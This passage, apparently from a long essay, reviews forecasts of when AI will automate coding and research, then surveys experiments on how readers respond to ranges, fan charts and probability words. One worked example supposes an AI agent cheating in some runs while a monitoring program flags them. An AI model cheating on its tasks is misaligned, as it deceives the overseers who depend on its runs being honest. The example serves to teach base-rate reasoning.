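Today's uplift is hard to measure, however. Kokotajlo's lower bound was 1.04, from a METR study that METR thought was biased downward. With that value, the same formula gives spring 2030. An Anthropic staff survey from April gave an average of 4, which is probably an overestimate. In some of these calculations, uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers now can shift the forecast by several years.

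Kokotajlo was encouraged that all three methods gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because they share the model's assumptions about computing power and the same people chose the inputs. In a footnote to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters acknowledge that they may have been "subconsciously biased" towards confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results when choosing most inputs.

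The August update also clarified that the forecasts would from then on assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Earlier forecasts had left this unclear, and the forecasters had interpreted it in different ways. A reader who expects governments or companies to slow AI down should therefore expect later dates, even if the model is right.

### The November revision

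The group made its most dramatic change on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates from METR's figures that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. In August, even the group's most aggressive model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. This is an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff, and that the company would prefer to a team of the world's best researchers working without AI.

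Comparing the 2027 dates in Kokotajlo's August and November forecasts understates how much his view changed, because the dates are for different milestones. The August date, November 2027, was for an Automated Coder, while the newer date is for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is harder to achieve. In August, he gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, so his median for that milestone is now at least a year earlier.

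Lifland and colleagues used several methods to get the new date:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

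The last method reuses the old model. The computer simulates many possible futures and discards those in which AI's effect on the pace of progress in November 2026 was far from 1.7. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4% of futures had reached that level. Filtering the futures this way is the correct way to learn from new evidence if the model is sound. But a model that gave less than a 4% chance to what happened may have the wrong structure, and filtering its futures leaves that structure unchanged. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion. They also found that the forecast date moves later if AI's effect must also have been 1.2 in May.

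The measurement, rather than the model, may be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration as low as 1.3, of which AI might account for a factor of about 1.2. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Even Cotra, who works at METR, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi (thezvi) agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

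Estimates of progress against *AI 2027*, including the group's own, changed quickly during 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, or 75% when averaged over individual predictions instead of categories. By August their estimate was 70 to 90%, with AI's effect on research speed well behind the other measures. In November, METR's report put that effect five months ahead of the scenario. Part of this change must reflect how hard the effect is to measure, since nobody had a comparable estimate from inside Anthropic in August.

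### A crowd that moved the other way

On Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. For most of the second half of that period, the AI Futures Project's dates were moving earlier. The two forecasts cover different events. The Metaculus question requires a single system to pass a fixed set of tests, including a kind of Turing test and an old video game. AI could automate most programming without anyone running that combination of tests.

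A median can also move later just because time has passed. If a forecaster always gives an event a 20% chance of happening in the next year, the median is always 3.1 years away. Each year without the event makes the median date a year later, although the forecaster's view hasn't changed. The group of people forecasting on Metaculus also changes, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland have published a record of their own views. In 2020, Lifland's median on the same Metaculus question was 2041, so a move of some months in the crowd's median is small by comparison.

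### Checking the trend against real research

The forecasts would be easier to judge if AI companies reported how well their systems perform on actual work. OpenAI began reporting this in September 2026 and extended its data in November.

The rise in its agents' success rates between March and October (from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight) implies time horizons, though only roughly. A logistic curve through the two October figures crosses 50% at about 2 hours 13 minutes, compared with 51 minutes in March. That is a doubling about every five months, only slightly slower than the four months Kokotajlo assumed in April. The same curves cross 80% at about 16 minutes in October and 13 minutes in March, which is a doubling only every 19 months. The agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, so the curve became flatter. (Two points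 per curve are very few, and the 80% values lie far outside the measured lengths.)

Whether OpenAI's data support the fast forecasts therefore depends on the success rate used. Naam uses an 80% success rate and argues that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. He estimates that the original scenario overstated by more than a hundredfold the length of real tasks that AI could complete.

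A constant hundredfold gap would matter less than it sounds, because it is less than seven doublings, or about 27 months at four months per doubling. Naam acknowledges this and makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing. An 80% horizon of a year on OpenAI's own tasks would be about 20 years away if the horizon doubled every 19 months, but a little over four years away if it doubled every four months.

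Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* disagrees with Naam about the size and growth of the gap. It suggests that time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that this gap is not growing quickly. On software engineering (SWE) tasks whose results are easy to check, it estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer than on METR's suite. Some of the disagreement probably comes from measuring horizons at different success rates. Success declines more gradually with task length on real work, which makes the gap much larger at 80% than at 50%.

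The two kinds of task also differ in ways that make any ratio doubtful. METR gives every model the same tasks and uses a program to check whether it passed. At OpenAI, researchers choose which tasks to give the agent, and both the length of a task and the agent's success are estimates. Naam's allowance for unclear instructions and faulty tools is also uncertain.

The overall success rate could rise without the agents improving if researchers changed which tasks they delegate. As an invented example, suppose agents succeed at 60% of monitoring tasks and 14% of coding tasks. If researchers delegate one monitoring task for every four coding tasks, the overall success rate is 23%. If they learn what the agents are good at and delegate 70% monitoring tasks and 30% coding tasks, it is 46%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports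 OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the actual rise.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction if researchers give better agents harder work of the same length. To find out, OpenAI would have to report rates for a fixed mix of tasks or test old and new agents on the same sample. It does publish rates by type of work, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure between August and October. A shift between categories could therefore move the average by several points, but only a very large shift could explain a doubling.

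Naam's evidence is weaker against the AI Futures Project's later forecasts than against dates based only on METR's time horizon. The group requires a horizon of a year or more for an Automated Coder, which already allows for some difference between tests and real work. Since August, it has also relied more on uplift than on time horizons. Uplift can be high even if agents often fail, because a programmer can discard the failures. Infobae describes a poll in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

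Automating research may be harder than automating code. Some researchers who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released with the November figures, said they had developed ideas together with OpenAI's coding assistant. Researchers who worked on later training stages and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

### What a dated forecast has to record

The Automated Coder forecasts will be hard to check because the definition depends on whether a company would give up its engineers or its AI first, a choice that no company is likely to face. OpenAI set itself an easier goal, an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and then announced that it had reached that goal according to its own measurements. To be scorable, a forecast needs an observable test and someone other than the developer to apply it.

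Judging forecasts against what happens also requires the whole distribution. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave a 10% chance that no Automated Coder would exist by April 2030, while Lifland's gave almost 50%. If none exists by then, the result would favour Lifland's forecast by nearly five to one. A reader who had only the two medians could say only that both dates had passed.

The forecast should also state its conditions. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies hold back AI development in 2027 and the Automated Coder arrives in 2031, nobody will know whether the forecast was wrong or its condition was not met. The forecasters could partly avoid this problem by also giving an unconditional date, or by defining in advance what would count as a slowdown.

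Forecasts that include intermediate steps can be tested earlier. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but says the prediction would have been better if it had been more precise and included milestones along the way. The AI Futures model had such a milestone, a pace of progress for November 2026, which let its makers discover within three months that something was wrong. They needed the August version of the model, with its original inputs and data, to make that comparison, so forecasters who want to score their predictions later need to keep old versions.

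## How readers respond to ranges, words and charts

Readers may remember only the median of a forecast, even when the forecaster publishes the full distribution and all its conditions. Officials and journalists often leave out the uncertainty because they expect that reporting it will make people trust them less. Psychologists and economists have tested both concerns in experiments on figures about unemployment, migration, COVID-19, inflation, climate change and military intelligence. None of these experiments used a figure about AI, so their lessons for AI are inferences from other fields.

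Leaving out uncertainty can also be harmful. In their 2019 review, van der Bles and colleagues discuss the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons. An official inquiry found it a "serious weakness" that the dossier did not make the intelligence committee's warnings about its evidence clear enough.

### Trust in a number and trust in its source

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave only the estimate, 1,484,000 people. Another added a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third replaced the range with the words "there is some uncertainty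 around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower".

Participants then rated the number and its source on scales from 1 to 7. Average trust in the number was 4.5 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. Trust in the writers of the report was 4.6, 4.6 and 4.2.

Van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four online experiments and expressed the effects as $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers:

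| Effect on | Numerical range | Sentence saying the number is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

An effect of −0.55 means that, about 65% of the time, a person who saw no mention of uncertainty would trust the number more than a person who saw the sentence. For the range, the figure is 54%, close to the 50% expected if the range made no difference.

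Readers can reasonably trust the unemployment figure somewhat less once they learn that it might be wrong. But the sentence made the figure seem much more uncertain than the range, which was only about 5% either way. Readers who don't know how large the uncertainty is may overestimate it.

Readers also paid little attention to the size of the uncertainty. The second experiment halved or doubled the width of the range, and changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". Neither change had a statistically significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that people had no context for judging whether a range was wide. This could be a serious problem for AI figures, because few readers know whether a range of 5 to 66 hours is normal or unusually wide for a time horizon.

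The third experiment used a range almost as wide as that one in relative terms. Participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range between 17,000 and 215,000, so the top was about 13 times the bottom. Adding the range did not significantly lower trust in the number. Trust did fall in another group, which saw "116,000 (±99,000)" instead. The ± format had no significant effect in the fourth experiment, so the evidence against it is mixed. Adding only the word "estimated" did not make people see the number as uncertain.

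The fourth experiment used migration, a more divisive subject. People who viewed immigration favourably trusted the number more, but stating the uncertainty had about the same effect on them as on people with negative views. That is somewhat encouraging for AI risk, which also divides opinion.

Readers on the BBC website saw one of three versions of a real article reporting that unemployment had unexpectedly risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. One version added the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Its readers found the figure slightly more uncertain but trusted it and the statisticians about as much as other readers did. The range included the previous rate of 3.8%, so the rise might have been noise, but the survey had no question about whether readers noticed this.

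*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using a COVID-19 hospitalisation rate. A range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a general sentence about uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the sentence lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

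Their second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, is more relevant to AI because it included a forecast. Some participants read that about 591 people a day would die of COVID-19 in the coming week, with a range from 371 to 1,081. The range had no significant effect on trust in the forecast or its makers. It also had no significant effect on how uncertain the forecast seemed, even though the top was almost three times the bottom. People may have taken little notice of the range, which could partly explain why it did not reduce trust. Stating uncertainty did not increase trust in either study.

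These results probably apply best to AI figures that resemble official statistics, such as incident counts, and less to a personal probability of catastrophe. AI Impacts' *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, a summary of the 2020 paper, points out that the experiments did not test probabilities that express someone's beliefs. British readers already trusted their government statisticians, rating them 5.3 out of 7 in the BBC experiment. An AI company that reports on its own models may start with less trust.

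### What a fan chart adds to a single line

In 2024, Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, recommended that the Bank of England stop using its fan charts, which surround a forecast line with shaded bands. *Anchors aweigh?*, by McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, tested whether fan charts work better than the alternatives.

Researchers showed charts of invented inflation data to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts. About half of the public participants thought that a single forecast line showed little uncertainty, although it gave no information about uncertainty. The researchers also used dot plots, in which each dot is one forecaster's prediction and the spread shows only how much the forecasters disagree. More than three quarters of the public participants read specific probabilities into them. Readers could easily misread charts of expert opinion on AI in the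 same way.

The second part of the study examined how people respond to a missed forecast. Participants saw 12 years of inflation and the central bank's past forecasts, then predicted inflation for the next three years. For each year, they also gave a range that would "almost certainly include the true value". Next they saw the bank's new forecast, either as a single line or as a fan covering 70% or 90% of likely outcomes. They could revise their answers then, again after learning the first year's actual inflation, and once more after the bank updated its forecast.

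Participants greatly underestimated the uncertainty. Between 65 and 75% gave ranges narrower than 1.25 percentage points, the width of the band that held the middle half of past inflation rates. If inflation followed a normal distribution, a range with a 95% chance of containing the true value would be about 3.6 points wide. Participants who had seen a single line gave ranges that averaged about 1 point. Gambling may explain some of this, because the experiment paid more for a narrow range that turned out to be right.

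The 90% fan widened people's ranges by about 0.12 percentage points, while the 70% fan had no significant effect at that stage. McMahon and colleagues conclude that wide fans help people learn how uncertain forecasts are. The improvement was small, though, and left most of the overconfidence in place.

The missed forecast had a larger effect. After seeing the bank's forecast, 90% of participants made predictions for the final year within half a percentage point of it. When the first year's inflation differed from the forecast, only 65% remained that close, the same share as before they had seen the bank's forecast. After the bank updated its forecast, the share rose to 84%. McMahon and colleagues interpret the remaining gap from 90% as a lasting loss of credibility.

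Fan charts reduced the harm from a missed forecast. Before the miss, the forecasts of people who saw a fan were about 0.03 points further from the bank's forecast than those of people who saw a single line. After a large upward miss that took inflation away from its expected path, the fan group's forecasts were about 0.25 points closer to the optimal forecast than the single-line group's. The 70% and 90% fans worked about equally well. Once the bank updated its forecast, the difference between fans and single lines was no longer statistically significant, so the study only suggests a longer-term benefit.

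AI forecasters could plausibly benefit in the same way. Someone who publishes only "2027" stands to lose more credibility if 2027 passes without the event than someone who also gave a 90% chance of it happening by 2050. But the simulated central bank's forecasts were the best possible by design, and its 90% fan contained 90% of the simulated outcomes, so readers were right to stay close to its forecast after a miss. No AI forecaster has either advantage. After a miss, the forecaster's model may be wrong, and readers may be right to abandon it. A fan that is too narrow could also make people overconfident.

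### Why "likely" means different things

Many organisations express probabilities in words with official definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very unlikely" for a probability below 10%, "likely" for one above 66% and "very likely" for one above 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study in which almost 11,000 people, in 25 samples and 17 languages, read eight sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probabilities. In every sample, people gave answers closer to 50% than the panel had intended. *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (Mother Jones, 2014) reports that the average answer for "very unlikely" was 41%, which is more than four times the official maximum, though the typical answer may have been lower.

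People bring their own definitions to words such as "likely". The 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues gives the example of one person who takes it to mean at least a 50% chance and another who takes it to mean at least 75%. The same word can also suggest a different probability depending on how common an event usually is or how bad it would be, so "unlikely" may not mean the same thing for an outage and for human extinction. Interpretations also vary with culture and language. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations differed from the IPCC's definitions much more than British readers' did.

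Official definitions of probability words also conflict. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" covers 66 to 100% for the IPCC, 66 to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60 to 90% for NATO. An event with a 95% chance is "likely" on the IPCC's scale but not on the other two.

Readers interpret probability words as intended more often when the numbers are printed next to them, but putting the numbers in a separate table helps little. In one of Budescu's studies, readers who could click a link to the table did so only one time in eight. Their estimates matched the official definitions 27% of the time, compared with 40% for readers who saw the numbers in the sentence. Budescu found that redefining the terms to fit ordinary usage would also raise agreement to about 40%.

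Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) report both figures for Budescu's readers in *Verbal probabilities*. They also tested the idea on 924 people, using sentences from American intelligence reports, and measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if someone thought "very unlikely" meant 1 to 15% and the official range was 5 to 20%, the ranges shared 10 of the 19 percentage points they covered together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% with numbers in brackets. A link to a table, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, helped much less.

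Even 66% is low, because participants could have copied the official range from the sentence in front of them. Some may have doubted that the authors meant what they wrote. The probability words may also be unnecessary. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment with 1,202 people in which numerical ranges, with or without words, produced better agreement than words alone.

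### What readers can recover from "deeply uncertain"

More than 100 experts produced the International AI Safety Report 2026, which governments use as a summary of the science. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes its finding that the overall trajectory of general-purpose AI remains "deeply uncertain". Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2026) reports that the experts consider different paths up to 2030, including one in which AI progress slows or plateaus.

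Readers can learn from this wording that the experts do not know which path AI will take and have not ruled out a plateau, but not how likely the experts think a plateau is. Someone who gives a plateau a 5% chance and someone who gives it 60% could both agree that AI "could" reach one. If the experts had called a plateau "unlikely (10–33%)", both would know that the experts disagreed with them.

The vaguer wording has a good reason behind it. The 100 experts may not agree on any narrow range, and a number can make them seem to know more than they do. But they could publish their disagreement, for example by saying that half of them put the chance of a plateau between 10% and 40% (invented numbers). "Deeply uncertain" also resembles the general statements that, in the experiments, lowered trust. Those statements qualified a specific number, though, so readers may respond differently when no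 number is given.

### "1 in 5" and "20%"

Some people who teach forecasting recommend writing "1 in 5" instead of "20%", because percentages remind people of school mathematics. They often cite research on natural frequencies, which are counts of cases. The advantage of counts is clearest when a reader has to combine several probabilities.

The chance that a warning is correct is easier to see from counts than from percentages. Suppose 1% of an AI agent's runs involve cheating, and a monitoring program flags 90% of those runs and 10% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 10 involve cheating and the program flags 9 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 honest runs. So 9 of the 108 flagged runs, or 1 in 12, involve cheating, though many people given just the percentages would guess that a flagged run probably did.

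A single probability involves no such calculation, so writing it as "1 in 5" probably helps less. This format can also mislead readers, who may think 1 in 40 is a larger risk than 1 in 25 because 40 is the larger number. Using the same denominator for both, as in 25 in 1,000 and 40 in 1,000, avoids this. A one-off event such as an AI catastrophe also has no real set of cases to count, so "1 in 10" has to refer to imagined worlds, like the 2,000 planets in the example about averaging probabilities.

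### Misreading error bars

Readers often assume that two estimates do not really differ if their error bars overlap. Suppose two AI models each answer a separate random set of questions. One scores 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 40 to 60%, and the other scores 66%, with an interval from 56 to 76%. The intervals overlap, but the 16-point difference has an interval of about 2 to 30 points, which excludes zero. The margin of error for the difference is about 14 points instead of 20 because independent errors partly cancel.

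Readers can make the opposite mistake when bars show one standard error instead of a 95% interval. Scores of 50% and 61%, each with a standard error of 5 points, have bars from 45 to 55 and from 56 to 66. The bars do not overlap, yet the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 25 points and includes zero. A chart therefore needs to state what its bars represent. McMahon and colleagues' charts use bars for the standard deviation of people's answers in one place and for confidence intervals in another, with a note explaining each.

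Another common mistake is to treat every value in a range as equally likely. McMahon and colleagues tested whether people understood that values near the central forecast were more likely than values far from it. They estimate that about 60% of the public understood this from a plain range and 68% from a fan chart. Some of the others may not have known the answer, rather than thinking that all values were equally likely.

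If a 95% range comes from a normal distribution, its middle half contains about 67% of the probability and its two outer quarters together contain only 28%. Treating every value as equally likely is a bigger mistake when the range is lopsided, as is common in AI. For example, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. A reader who made this mistake would expect about 35 hours and see an 89% chance that the true value was above 12, although METR's own checks suggest that it is probably lower than 12.

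### One headline written three ways

METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving shows what these findings mean for a journalist:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Point only | Anthropic's AI models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, METR estimates |
| Point with range | Anthropic's AI models are improving about 1.9 times as fast as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), METR estimates |
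| Range with evidence quality | The second version, followed by: "Other ways of analysing the data gave results as low as 1.1, and Anthropic withheld much of the evidence from the public." |

Many readers would probably take the first version as more certain than it is, as they did with the single forecast line. If the results of the trust experiments apply here, the range in the second version would slightly reduce trust in the figure and hardly affect trust in METR. But readers might not notice how wide the range is. "Somewhere between one and a half times and almost three times as fast" would make the width clearer, although nobody has tested this wording.

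The sentence added in the third version describes the quality of the underlying evidence, which the range leaves out. This is indirect uncertainty, which van der Bles and colleagues left for future research. The sentence should name Anthropic as the company responsible for the decision, because readers might otherwise trust METR less. It also gives the lowest alternative result, because "the estimate is uncertain" would not show how uncertain it is.

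A news site could test the three versions as the BBC did, by showing each to a random share of its readers. It could ask those readers about trust and about how likely they think it is that Anthropic's pace has hardly changed. Their answers would show whether they understood the uncertainty and whether they accepted it.
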